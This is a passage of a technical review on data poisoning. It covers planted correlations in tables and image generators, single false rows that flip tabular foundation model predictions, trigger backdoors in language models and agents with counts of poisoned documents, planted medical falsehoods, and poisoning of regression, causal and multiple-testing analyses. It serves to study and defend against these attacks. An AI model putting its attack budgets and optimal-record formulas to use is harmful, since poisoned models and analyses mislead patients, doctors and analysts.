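Swapping the stroke values of a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old patient also disturbs the relation between strokes and age. Thirty such swaps would be hard to notice, but 250 could visibly weaken a correlation that doctors expect. Mohus and colleagues propose exchanging values only between records that agree in every other column, so that the targeted pairwise relation is the only one that changes. The attacker can also make several pairs of features rise or fall together by recoding some columns.

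Finding enough matching records is difficult. Ten additional yes-or-no columns divide 10,000 patients into 1,024 groups, with fewer than ten patients each on average. At a 10% stroke rate, many groups would contain no stroke to exchange, so Mohus and colleagues did not test the multi-feature version. An attacker might match patients on only a few important columns, such as age and sex, and accept small disturbances elsewhere.

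### Experiments with image generators

A generative model learns to produce new data that resemble its training data, so it should reproduce a planted correlation along with the real ones. Mohus and colleagues tested this with two image generators. In D-GAN, one network produces images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. DDPM-IP is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image step by step. The training images came from CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits labeled for features such as lipstick, and Recipe1M, a set of food photographs paired with recipes. For each setting, the researchers trained ten models on clean data and ten on poisoned data, because models trained on identical data can differ by chance.

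To link lipstick with an open mouth, the researchers removed portraits that had only one of the two features and added portraits that had both or neither. The added portraits came from a part of the dataset they had set aside, so every poisoned example was an unaltered photograph with its usual label. Separate classifiers then identified the features in the generated images.

| Features | Generator | Correlation after clean training | After poisoned training |
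| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mouth slightly open, lipstick | D-GAN | 0.131 | 0.483 |
| High cheekbones, male | D-GAN | −0.135 | 0.440 |
| Mouth slightly open, lipstick | DDPM-IP | 0.018 | 0.201 |
| High cheekbones, male | DDPM-IP | −0.063 | 0.161 |
| Olive oil, eggs | D-GAN | −0.143 | −0.117 |
| Vanilla extract, baking soda | D-GAN | 0.000 | 0.275 |

All six correlations moved in the intended direction, and all the changes were statistically significant. The correlation for the olive oil and egg images changed least. These ingredients rarely appear together, so the attack first had to offset a real negative correlation. Mutual information fell slightly as the two features came closer to independence.

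The largest attack that Mohus and colleagues describe replaces 70,170 of 121,599 portraits, or 58%, to link high cheekbones with being male. By the formula above, this raises the correlation in the training data from about −0.25 to more than 0.9. Correlations in the generated images were far weaker, at 0.440 and 0.161. However, the models may have been trained on data with fewer replacements, because the paper elsewhere limits replacement to about 20% of the dataset, the size of the part set aside. Reaching 58% would mean reusing many photographs.

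A separate series of D-GAN models gives a better idea of how large a share of the data an attacker needs. The researchers tried to link lipstick with an open mouth, raising the attacker's share of the portraits from 0% to 30% in steps of five percentage points, again with ten models at each step. The correlation was not significantly higher than in clean models at 5%, but it was at 10%, and it continued to grow with the attacker's share. Larger groups of models might have revealed an effect at 5% too. These shares are larger than the 0.6% in the stroke table because an analyst who tests the table works directly with the altered counts, while an image generator learns the counts in its data imperfectly and a classifier then has to estimate them from the generated pictures.

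The labels add further noise. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) asked two people to label portraits independently and found that their agreement on high cheekbones was essentially random. Wu and colleagues also estimated that about 20% of the portraits labelled as having a slightly open mouth did not have one. The classifier that Mohus and colleagues used could predict the cheekbone labels well, so those labels must follow something visible in the photographs, though perhaps not cheekbones. The planted correlation was therefore real in the labels, but it is less certain how clearly a person would see it in the faces.

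The experiments with columns of numbers were much less successful. Mohus and colleagues tried to strengthen or weaken the relations between the average amounts of red, green and blue in the portraits. Only one of six attacks on D-GAN had a significant effect by both measures. On DDPM-IP, two attempts to weaken a relation worked, but an attempt to strengthen the one between green and blue significantly weakened it instead. These results don't cast doubt on the theorem, which concerns exchanges of single values, whereas the researchers had to replace whole photographs with the nearest available ones. The three colours were also already so strongly correlated that there was little room to strengthen the relations between them.

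### How well the attack stays hidden

Mohus and colleagues describe associative poisoning as stealthy. They prove that it leaves the marginal distributions of the training data unchanged, although comparing pairs of columns with trusted figures could expose the change. Their claim that the attack is also stealthy in the generated images rests on experiments with mixed results.

The researchers counted the attack as stealthy if the poisoned models did not differ significantly from clean ones in how often each feature appeared or in image quality. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of the training images. This score differed significantly between poisoned and clean models in three of the six settings in the table above. The poisoned D-GAN models scored worse on both pairs of facial features and better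 on vanilla and baking soda. In the colour experiments, the successful attempt to weaken the relation between red and blue in DDPM-IP also shifted the average amount of blue.

Mohus and colleagues answer that a real victim would not have clean models for comparison, and that the images look alike to the eye. This defence is reasonable, since a developer who saw a slightly worse score would probably adjust the training settings before suspecting sabotage. But it means the attack escapes notice partly because the victim has nothing to compare the model with.

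The frequencies of the individual features did not differ significantly between clean and poisoned models in any of the six settings, but the test was weak. Among the 20 D-GAN models trained on the cheekbone data, ten clean and ten poisoned, the share of generated faces with high cheekbones ranged from 6% to 51%. In 18 of them, it was below the 45% found in the training portraits. With so much variation, a test on so few models could easily miss a shift of several percentage points. A developer with a single model would have even less chance of noticing one.

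## How predictive models take up the false pattern

After 250 swaps, the invented stroke table shows a 15% risk for patients on the drug and a 5% risk for the others. A model given only the drug column will learn these two figures, whatever its design. Real tables have many columns, and the model's design then affects how many patients' predictions change and how many altered records it takes to change them.

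### Averages, branches and shortcuts

A linear model gives each column one coefficient and adds up the contributions. If the drug is the only column, its coefficient is the difference between the two groups' stroke rates, and each swap raises it by 2/5,000, or 0.04 percentage points. The attacker's choice of patients doesn't matter, because the model spreads the false effect evenly over everyone who took the drug.

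A decision tree sorts records by a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts the average outcome of the training records with the same answers, so it can treat a small group separately. Suppose 50 of the patients on the drug are over 80 and diabetic, and five of them had a stroke. An attacker makes 20 swaps between members of this group and patients who did not take the drug, which raises the number of strokes in the group from five to 25. A tree that sorts patients by drug, age and diabetes now predicts a 50% risk for these 50 patients, and still predicts 10% for the other 4,950 patients on the drug. A linear model with the same three columns has no coefficient for the combination, so its estimate of the drug's effect rises by less than one percentage point. A chi-square test of drug against stroke does not reveal the change either, because its result is only 1.8, far below the 3.84 needed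 for significance.

A neural network can represent both the true pattern and the false one, and which it learns depends partly on which is easier to learn. Geirhos and colleagues coined the term "shortcut learning" for this in 2020, according to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026). In 2019, McCoy and colleagues showed that the language model BERT relied on how many words two sentences shared when judging whether one followed from the other.

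*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for when this happens in a toy dataset. Each record has a label of +1 or −1 and two features. The true feature always has the same sign as the label and a size of β_c. The misleading feature has a size of β_s and agrees with the label only in a share α of the records. The shortcut wins when

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

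When training starts with all weights at zero, the first step of gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each feature's weight in proportion to the average product of the feature and the label. This average is β_c for the true feature and β_s(2α − 1) for the misleading one, where β_c and β_s are the sizes of the two features and α is the fraction of examples in which the misleading feature agrees with the label. At α = 0.9, the misleading feature gets more weight at first if it is more than 1.25 times as large as the true feature, even though the true feature always agrees with the label.

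The drug column is a poor shortcut by this measure. After 250 swaps, the drug and stroke entries agree for 5,500 of the 10,000 patients, so α is 0.55 and the column would have to be ten times as large as a perfect predictor. But hospitals don't have perfect predictors of stroke, and a network is more likely to use a planted feature when the true features are weak.

Researchers have not settled why models favour shortcuts. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews experiments in which deeper networks favoured shortcuts more strongly than linear models did. It also reviews work that found a bias towards simple functions even in untrained networks with random weights. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a proof for one simple setting, in which the true rule depends on two features jointly.

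*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as a form of data compression. A complex rule takes more space to write down than a simple one, so it improves compression only if it shortens the description of the data by more than that extra space. With few records the saving is too small, and the network learns the simple shortcut. With more records it may switch to the complex feature. In a poisoned database, additional records help only if they come from an unaltered source.

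Networks can also learn a false pattern from very few examples. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022), image classifiers learned a link between a background and a class from 100 examples, less than 0.2% of the training data, and in some cases from 10 or 20.

### One false row, read at prediction time

All of these models have to train on the altered records before the records can do any harm, but tabular foundation models do not. A developer trains such a model once, mostly on synthetic tables. The user then gives it a set of labelled rows, called the context, and one new row, whose label the model predicts in a single pass. Some data platforms now run these models directly on a company's working tables, so anyone who can write to such a table can influence the next prediction.

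Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, measured how many false rows this takes for two current models, TabICL and TabPFN. He used 30 public datasets with two possible outcomes and only numerical columns, and both models performed well on all of them. Each context held between 432 and 2,400 rows. He drew 1,480 targets from the rows outside the context and counted only attacks on targets that the model had classified correctly beforehand, which left 1,307 for TabICL and 1,316 for TabPFN.

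The attack replaced between one and five randomly chosen context rows with exact copies of the target, each given the wrong label. A control arm made the same replacements but kept the true label, so any difference between the arms must come from the label and not from the presence of a copy. For comparison, Alparslan also trained three conventional models on the same contexts: a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees; CatBoost, which adds up the outputs of many shallow trees; and a logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. The table shows the share of correct predictions that flipped to the wrong label, averaged over the datasets.

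| False rows | TabICL | TabPFN | Random forest | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 53% | 65% | 99% | 52% | 2% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% | 99% | 80% | 3% |
| 3 | 94% | 97% | 99% | 93% | 5% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 9% |

Copies that carried the true label made only one correct prediction wrong in the whole experiment. Adding one such copy also corrected 79% of the predictions that TabICL had got wrong without an attack, and 84% of those that TabPFN had got wrong.

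The results varied widely between datasets. A single false row flipped every targeted prediction on a dataset of brain recordings and none on a dataset of pulsars. The two foundation models were vulnerable on much the same datasets, while CatBoost was vulnerable on different ones, even though its average was almost the same as TabICL's. Genuine duplicates gave the best protection. Seventeen targets already had an exact duplicate with the true label in the context, and a single false copy flipped none of their predictions in either foundation model.

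The random forest's result follows almost entirely from its settings. Each of its 100 trees trains on a random sample of rows drawn with replacement, and such a sample contains any given row with a probability of

1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 63%

where n is the number of rows. The trees keep splitting until every final group has only one label. A tree that received the false copy will therefore put the target in the copy's group and predict the wrong label. About 63 of the 100 trees received it, which is a majority. The only targets that withstood one false row had a genuine duplicate, which stops the trees from forming a group with a single label.

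CatBoost's trees stop after six levels, so each has at most 64 final groups, and a false copy usually shares its group with genuine rows. The logistic regression can't isolate a single row at all, and one false copy changed its predicted probability by a median of only 0.003. But it was also the least accurate of the five models when there was no attack.

The false row affected the two foundation models in different ways. TabICL turns each row into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow, and uses the target's arrow to classify it. Where the prediction flipped, one false copy had turned the target's arrow by about 39 degrees on average, towards the mean of the wrong class. Five copies turned it by about 59 degrees. The class means hardly moved, because a false copy is only one of hundreds of rows in its class.

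TabPFN takes a weighted vote among the context rows. For targets whose predictions flipped after one false copy was added, rows of the wrong class had held 11% of the weight before the attack. The copy took only 31%, but the weight on genuine rows of the wrong class also rose, to 45%, and together they outvoted the true label. With three copies, the false rows held 72% of the weight and were usually enough to flip the prediction by themselves.

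Alparslan concludes that the models draw sound inferences from forged evidence. An exact copy of the target is the most relevant evidence a single row can supply, and the model cannot check the copy's label. Adding such a row is quite different from planting a correlation across a population, because the row describes only one case and leaves the relation between any two columns of the table almost unchanged. Performance on the other test rows also barely changed. An attacker could use such a row to get one loan approved, but not to make doctors distrust a drug.

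The attacker has to know the target's values in advance, which is easy for someone who submits the case. Exact copies of the target are the easiest form of the attack to notice, and Alparslan did not test rows that only resemble it. But the attacker can delete the false row once the model has made its prediction, and a later audit of the table would not find it unless someone had saved the context the model used.

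### Backdoors as planted correlations

A backdoor has the same form as the false link between the drug and strokes, with a trigger in place of the drug and a chosen output in place of the stroke, but the trigger almost never occurs in genuine data. Suppose five of the 10,000 patient records carry a ward code that no real ward uses, and all five show a stroke. With the total still at 1,000 strokes, the correlation φ between the code and strokes is only 0.07, less than half of what 250 swaps produced with the drug. But a model that learns that every patient with the code had a stroke will predict a stroke whenever a record contains the code, and will make normal predictions for all other patients.

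*Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) uses this resemblance to look for words that occur suspiciously often with one label. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), however, concludes that without strong assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a trigger from an ordinary feature. Its example is an image classifier with a backdoor that responds to hats. Backdoors can also arise from unaltered data. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes "natural backdoors" in models that analyse program code, where certain words control the output because the training data were biased.

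Linear models resisted Alparslan's single false rows, but they do not resist backdoors. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) planted triggers in two standard sets of small images and trained several kinds of classifier on them, including a random forest and a linear support vector machine. The backdoors worked in at least 96.7% of attempts in every condition. The largest drop in accuracy on clean images was 3.3 percentage points, in the linear model with 20% of the data poisoned. A linear model can capture a trigger with a few coefficients because the trigger always looks the same and always appears with the same label, whereas a false copy of one patient has no such feature of its own.

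### How many documents a language model needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the 250-document experiment by Anthropic and its British partners. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish.

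With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but with 100, none did. The measure of the effect was perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. An increase of 50 already meant visibly degraded text, and the successful attacks ended above 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035%, more than twenty times that share, for the smallest model trained on the usual amount of text for its size. The results were about the same for both.

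Smaller experiments supported this. When Souly and colleagues trained an existing model further so that a trigger made it switch from English to German, the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The same was true of fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

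These experiments do not show whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that commercial models go through, though further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Gibberish and a change of language are also simple behaviours, which the researchers chose partly because they are easy to measure.

In a later test of a harder case, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, then used only clean data to turn the resulting models into agents that carry out commands on a computer. The backdoor survived this clean training. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model, at 4 billion parameters, produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of the test prompts, compared with 13% for the smallest. With the weaker trigger and 2,500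 poisoned documents, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, the command appeared on only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run, compared with 20% when 0.1% of the data was poisoned. A more complicated behaviour that has to survive more training apparently needs more poisoned data.

The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor during fine-tuning has varied widely between studies. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs that tried to give an agent a hidden habit of calling a particular tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor, even where these made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), 23 poisoned examples were enough to plant backdoors in small add-ons for existing models with a success rate above 90%.

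*ToxScreen* (2026) gives a reason not to treat any of these numbers as universal. It tested several kinds of backdoor on models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and found no clear pattern in which ones took hold. A backdoor that caused wrong classifications worked almost perfectly on the smallest models and well on most larger ones, but succeeded in only 2% to 15% of attempts on Llama-3.1-8B. Yet that model was among the easiest to train to stop refusing harmful requests. The evidence supports a narrower rule: for a given behaviour and training method, adding clean data does little to raise the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs.

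### False statements without a trigger

An attacker who wants a model to repeat a false claim to everyone who asks does not need a trigger. In medicine, the best-known test of this is a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* by Alber, Yang and colleagues. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a notice from a US health agency, describes how they planted false medical information in a popular training dataset for language models. According to NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data, or one token in 100,000, was enough to raise the risk of medical harm significantly.

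The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers to adversarial prompts, a figure that may not apply to ordinary patients' questions. The poisoned models did as well as before on standard language benchmarks. A benchmark averages over many subjects, so a model can be wrong about one vaccine without losing a noticeable number of points. A hospital choosing a model by its benchmark scores would therefore have no warning. To detect the poisoning, the hospital would have to test the model on the poisoned subject, but it has no way of knowing in advance which subject that is.

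In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a milder pattern, a preference for one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped. For the largest model, the rate rose from 52.5% to 63.7% when 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned, and to 71.5% with 0.1%.

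The smallest model shifted by only 3 percentage points at 0.001%, against 11 for the largest. Graf and colleagues trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest model received 20 times as many poisoned tokens at the same share. Comparing models by the number of poisoned tokens makes most of the difference disappear:

| Model | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens (approx.) | Shift in preference |
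| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2,600,000 | 18.6 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5,200,000 | 18.7 points |

The number of poisoned tokens seems to matter more than their share here too, although differences in model size could explain some of the pattern.

Fine-tuning on clean examples removed most of this shift in preferences. The largest model kept less than 15% of it, and the smallest kept about 40%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite for their backdoor, which was strongest in the largest model after the same kind of clean training. The difference may be because fine-tuning gives a model plenty of practice in answering ordinary questions evenly, but none in responding to the trigger, which the clean examples never contain.

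### A constant number or a constant share

Some of these budgets stay about the same when the database grows, and others grow with it.

| Attacker's aim | What the attacker needs as the data grow | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change one prediction | About the same number of records | One to three copies among up to 2,400 rows |
| Plant a simple backdoor | About the same number | 250 documents among 6 to 260 billion tokens |
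| Make a false correlation statistically significant | A number that grows with the square root of the data | 30 swaps for 10,000 patients, 294 for a million |
| Give a false correlation a chosen strength | The same share | 5% of records for risks of 15% and 5% |
| Make a language model worse overall | Roughly the same share | Perplexity rises as a power of the poisoned share |

The last row comes from Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, who trained matched pairs of language models on clean and poisoned text. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text approximately followed

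Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share. C and a depend on the size of the model and the length of its training, so the same share does not do exactly the same damage everywhere. Still, an attacker with a fixed number of documents does less and less harm as the clean text around them grows.

The difference between these cases probably comes from how much genuine data contradicts the false pattern. Every new patient who takes the drug and stays healthy is evidence against the planted link to strokes, so the attacker has to add more forged records as the hospital admits more patients. No genuine patient has the invented ward code, and no ordinary document contains the trigger phrase, so additional clean data doesn't contradict the planted rule. Only records that closely resemble a particular patient can contradict forged evidence about that patient, which is why a few genuine duplicates protected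 Alparslan's targets better than thousands of other rows did. For the image generators, about 10% of the data had to be planted because thousands of genuine portraits already showed every combination of lipstick and open mouths.

It is harder to say whether false medical claims need a fixed number of poisoned documents or a number that grows with the dataset. Training text contains much correct medicine that contradicts them, which suggests that the number should grow. But the figures from Graf and colleagues suggest a constant number, perhaps because few ordinary web pages compare Boeing with Airbus directly. If so, a false claim about a rare disease might need only a small, fixed number of documents, while one about aspirin would need enough to counter everything else written about it.

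## How regression and causal conclusions are shifted

Many analyses produce a finding, such as "the drug works", rather than a prediction for each patient. The finding usually depends on whether one number, such as a regression coefficient, is positive and statistically significant. To change the finding, an attacker has to move that number past zero or past the threshold for significance. In some datasets, adding a single record can move it far enough.

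### How one record moves a regression line

Linear regression draws the line that makes the squared vertical distances between the line and the records as small as possible in total. In the simplest case the line goes through the origin, so the predicted value of y is b times x, where b is the slope. Adding a record (x₀, y₀) changes the slope by

x₀(y₀ − bx₀) / (S + x₀²)

where b is the old slope and S is the sum of the squared x values of the existing records. The expression in the first pair of brackets is the residual, the distance between the new record and the old line. How far out the record lies compared with the others is its leverage, x₀²/(S + x₀²), which runs from 0 to 1. The change in the slope equals the leverage times the residual, divided by x₀. A record far out on the old line has no residual and changes nothing, and a record with x₀ near zero changes very little however strange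 its y value is.

Suppose a dataset has 100 records in which x and y are unrelated, so the regression slope is 0, and the squared x values add up to 100. Adding the point (5, 5) raises the slope to (5 × 5) / (100 + 5²) = 0.2.

Analysts test whether a slope could be due to chance by dividing it by its standard error, which gives a statistic called t. The squared y values now add up to 125. The line accounts for 0.2² × 125 = 5 of that, leaving 120. Dividing 120 by 100, the number of records minus one for the slope, gives a residual variance of 1.2. The standard error is √(1.2/125), or 0.098, and t is 0.2/0.098 = 2.04. The threshold for significance at the usual 5% level is 1.98, so one record has made a null result significant.

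Records closer to the rest of the data have less leverage, and the attacker needs more of them:

| Each added record | Records needed for significance | Resulting slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 22 | 0.18 |
| (2, 2) | 6 | 0.19 |
| (3, 3) | 3 | 0.21 |
| (5, 5) | 1 | 0.20 |

A typical x value in this dataset is about 1, so a 5 would stand out in a plot. Checking only the residuals is less reliable, because a record with high leverage pulls the line towards itself. The point (20, 5) would also produce a slope of 0.2, with a t of 4.4, but its residual from the new line would be just 1, the same as a typical record's.

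The false slope does little harm to predictions, raising the average squared error on the 100 original records from 1.00 to 1.04. A test of predictive accuracy could easily miss this increase, even though the written conclusion has changed from "no relation" to "a significant relation".

### From ruined predictions to chosen coefficients

Early research on poisoned regression focused on attacks against the model's predictions. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) described *Manipulating Machine Learning* as the first systematic study of such attacks on linear regression. Their main attack starts with a set of false records, fits the model, adjusts each false record slightly to increase the model's error as much as possible, and repeats the fitting and adjustment until the error stops growing. Earlier attacks on classifiers kept each false record's label fixed, but this one also adjusts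 the y value, which made it considerably stronger.

In a 2018 experiment that Hershkovitz listed as a real-world case, researchers poisoned the data used to train a model that predicts patients' doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, from their age, genes and other medicines. When false records made up 20% of the training data, half of the predicted doses changed by at least 139% and a tenth by at least 359%. At 8%, half changed by at least 75%. A faster attack, which uses only some summary statistics of the data and needs little access to the model, took at most about a tenth of a second, while the first attack took up to seven minutes. The faster attack usually did less damage. The same paper introduced TRIM, a defence that repeatedly refits the model without the records that fit worst.

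A doctor would probably notice a recommended dose several times too high. Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, studied an attacker who wants people to misread the model. Such an attacker could shrink a coefficient so that an important variable looks irrelevant, enlarge one so that a trivial variable looks important, or change its sign. For a regression with several columns, the effect of one added record is

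new β = β + A x₀(y₀ − x₀ᵀβ) / (1 + x₀ᵀA x₀), with A = (XᵀX)⁻¹

where β is the list of coefficients, X is the table of explanatory columns and x₀ is the new record's row. With a single column, A is 1/S and the formula reduces to the one above.

Li and colleagues limited the false record's distance from the origin and derived an exact formula for the most damaging record within that limit. In the 100-record example, the point (5, 5) is about 7.1 from the origin. The most damaging record at that distance is roughly (4.5, 5.5), which gives a slope of 0.204, so the simple guess of (5, 5) is already close to the optimum.

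Li and colleagues tested the method on 536 daily records from 2009 to 2011, using seven international stock indexes to predict the returns of the Istanbul exchange. Adding one calculated record changed the chosen coefficient far more than adding the best of 10,000 random records of the same length. It also changed some of the other coefficients considerably, which an analyst might notice, so they added a penalty for changing the others. With this penalty and a larger limit on the record's length, now 1, they reduced the sixth coefficient to zero and left the rest almost unchanged. If the returns are stored as fractions, a record of length 1 contains daily moves of tens of percentage points, and a check for plausible values would reject it.

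An attacker who can alter existing records has more freedom. Li and colleagues considered one who adds some multiple of a single pattern to each row of the table. They found that a coefficient can be moved without limit once the total change reaches the table's smallest singular value, which measures how close the columns are to duplicating one another. Regression cannot divide an effect between two identical columns, so the closer the columns are to being duplicates, the smaller the change an attacker needs.

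### Estimates of cause and effect

A regression coefficient shows an association, and researchers who want to know what a treatment causes have to allow for the fact that treated patients differ from untreated ones. One widely used method is augmented inverse-probability weighting. It combines a model of who gets the treatment with two models of how patients fare. For a patient with characteristics x, e(x) is the estimated probability of being treated, μ₁(x) is the predicted outcome with treatment, and μ₀(x) is the predicted outcome without it. Each record then receives a score:

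score = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) + [a/e(x)] [y − μ₁(x)] − [(1 − a)/(1 − e(x))] [y − μ₀(x)]

Here y is the actual outcome, and a is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others. The difference between the two predictions is a first guess at the treatment's effect on a patient. The remaining terms correct this guess for the prediction's error, and only one applies to each patient. The average score over all records is the estimated effect.

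For treated patients, the correction has a weight of 1/e(x). If only 2% of frail patients receive a drug, each treated frail patient represents 50 similar patients, so the weight is 50. Suppose a study has 1,000 patients and an estimated effect of 0.5. An attacker adds a frail, treated patient whose outcome is 2 units below the prediction. If the models predict an effect of 0.5 for this patient too, the correction is 50 × −2 = −100, which lowers the estimate by 100/1,001, or about 0.1. Five such records would bring it almost to zero. If half of frail patients normally received the drug, the weight would be 2 and the same outcome would lower the estimate by 0.004.

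Statisticians value doubly robust estimators because they give the right answer in large samples if either the treatment model or the outcome model is correct. This protects against a badly chosen model, but not against false records. *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (Kim, 2026) presents a way to measure how far such records could move an estimate. The analyst first lists false records that would pass the study's checks, and limits how many could come from any one patient profile, contributor or hospital, and from the whole network. The audit then finds the selection within those limits that moves the estimate furthest in a chosen direction.

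With the fitted models held fixed, adding k records moves the estimate by

(sum of the k differences between each record's score and the current estimate) / (n + k)

where n is the original number of records. Because the differences simply add up, the audit can rank the candidates by their individual effect and work down the list, skipping any record that would exceed a limit. Choosing the best-looking option at each step, known as a greedy method, often misses the best combination. Kim proves that it finds the exact worst case here, provided the limits are nested, so that each contributor belongs to one hospital and each hospital to one network.

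In practice, an analyst would refit the models after new records arrive, which weakens the attack. Kim illustrates this with simulated data from two sites, where the true effect is 0.5 and treatment is rare among people with low x. The most damaging additions are treated people with low x and poor outcomes, and untreated people with high x and good outcomes. The estimate turns negative after two added records if the models are held fixed, and after four if the full analysis is rerun.

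In larger simulations with 1,500 records and a true effect of 0.5, the damage depended heavily on whether similar people received different treatments. Fifteen selected records lowered the estimate by a median of 0.11 when treated and untreated people were broadly alike, and by 1.76 when they differed strongly. Adding 15 plausible records at random had almost no effect in either case, so a study's resistance to random errors is a poor guide to its resistance to an attacker. In very small numbers, copies of the single most damaging record worked about as well as varied records, but at 5% of the data they moved the estimate only half as far. Presumably the copies raise the refitted treatment model's estimate of how often such patients are treated, which lowers their weight.

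Kim also audited a real study of 1,566 American smokers. The original estimate was that quitting smoking adds 3.40 kg of body weight over about ten years, with a standard error of 0.44 kg. Every record in the catalogue combined a real participant's characteristics with an outcome near the edge of the normal range. Kim also tested a version that capped each statistical weight at five.

| Records added | Lowest and highest estimate | With weights capped at five |
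| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.4 kg | 3.4 kg |
| 0.5% (about 8) | 2.5 to 4.3 kg | 2.8 to 4.1 kg |
| 1% (16) | 2.1 to 4.9 kg | 2.3 to 4.6 kg |
| 2% (about 31) | 1.4 to 5.6 kg | 1.5 to 5.3 kg |

Sixteen records can therefore move the estimate by about three standard errors, well outside the usual 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 4.3 kg. But the estimate stayed positive, at about 0.04 kg, even when the attacker added 5%, or nearly 80 records. A claim that quitting leads to some weight gain is therefore much safer here than a claim about how much.

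The cap helped only a little in this study, although in simulations with very unequal groups it cut the error under attack by up to 84%. In a simulated network of eight sites, strict limits on each contributor reduced the possible movement by 60% when the models were held fixed, but by only 9% when they were refitted. The limits did prevent any one contributor from supplying more than one of the false records, so an attacker would need to control many accounts.

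All these figures are for an attacker who knows the whole analysis and can only add records. Attackers can also withhold values, and Kim cites work by Koyuncu and colleagues in which this changes which variable appears to cause which.

### Attacks on many tests at once

Researchers who test hundreds of columns expect some false positives, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is a common way to limit them. It controls the false discovery rate, the share of reported discoveries that are expected to be false. The analyst sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

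p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ i × q/N

and reports that result and all those above it on the list as discoveries. Here i is the position on the list and q is the tolerated share of false discoveries, for example 10%.

The threshold rises with each position, and an attacker can exploit this. Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 tests with q at 10%, and the three smallest p-values are 0.00015, 0.00025 and 0.0006. The thresholds for the first three positions are 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003, so none of the three passes, and the hospital reports nothing if the other values also miss their thresholds. If an attacker changes one large p-value to 0.00001, those three values each move down one position. The 0.00015 is now below the second threshold and the 0.00025 below the third, so the hospital reports three discoveries, including the forged one.

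Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, measured how badly this can break the procedure's guarantee. They simulated 1,000 tests, of which 100 had a real effect, with q at 10%. Without an attack, 9% of discoveries were false on average. The table shows the share of false discoveries after an attacker changes some p-values of tests with no real effect. Signal strength is the average distance, in standard deviations, between a test with a real effect and one without.

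| P-values changed | Weak signals (1) | Stronger signals (2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 14% |
| 5 | 81% | 26% |
| 10 | 84% | 36% |
| 100 | 91% | 72% |

The 75% figure makes the attack look more damaging than it was. When signals are weak, the procedure usually reports no discoveries, and the share of false discoveries is counted as zero. A single forged result then becomes the only discovery, and the share rises to 100%. The attack added only 1.4 discoveries on average, though even one would be serious if it led to a drug trial.

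When signals are strong, forged discoveries make up a smaller share of the total because there are many genuine ones. Chen and colleagues also tested a fraud detector on batches of 1,000 real credit card transactions, 100 of them fraudulent. Changing one p-value raised the share of false alarms only from 9% to 10%. Changing 20 raised it to 31% and increased the number of flagged transactions from about 58 to 89.

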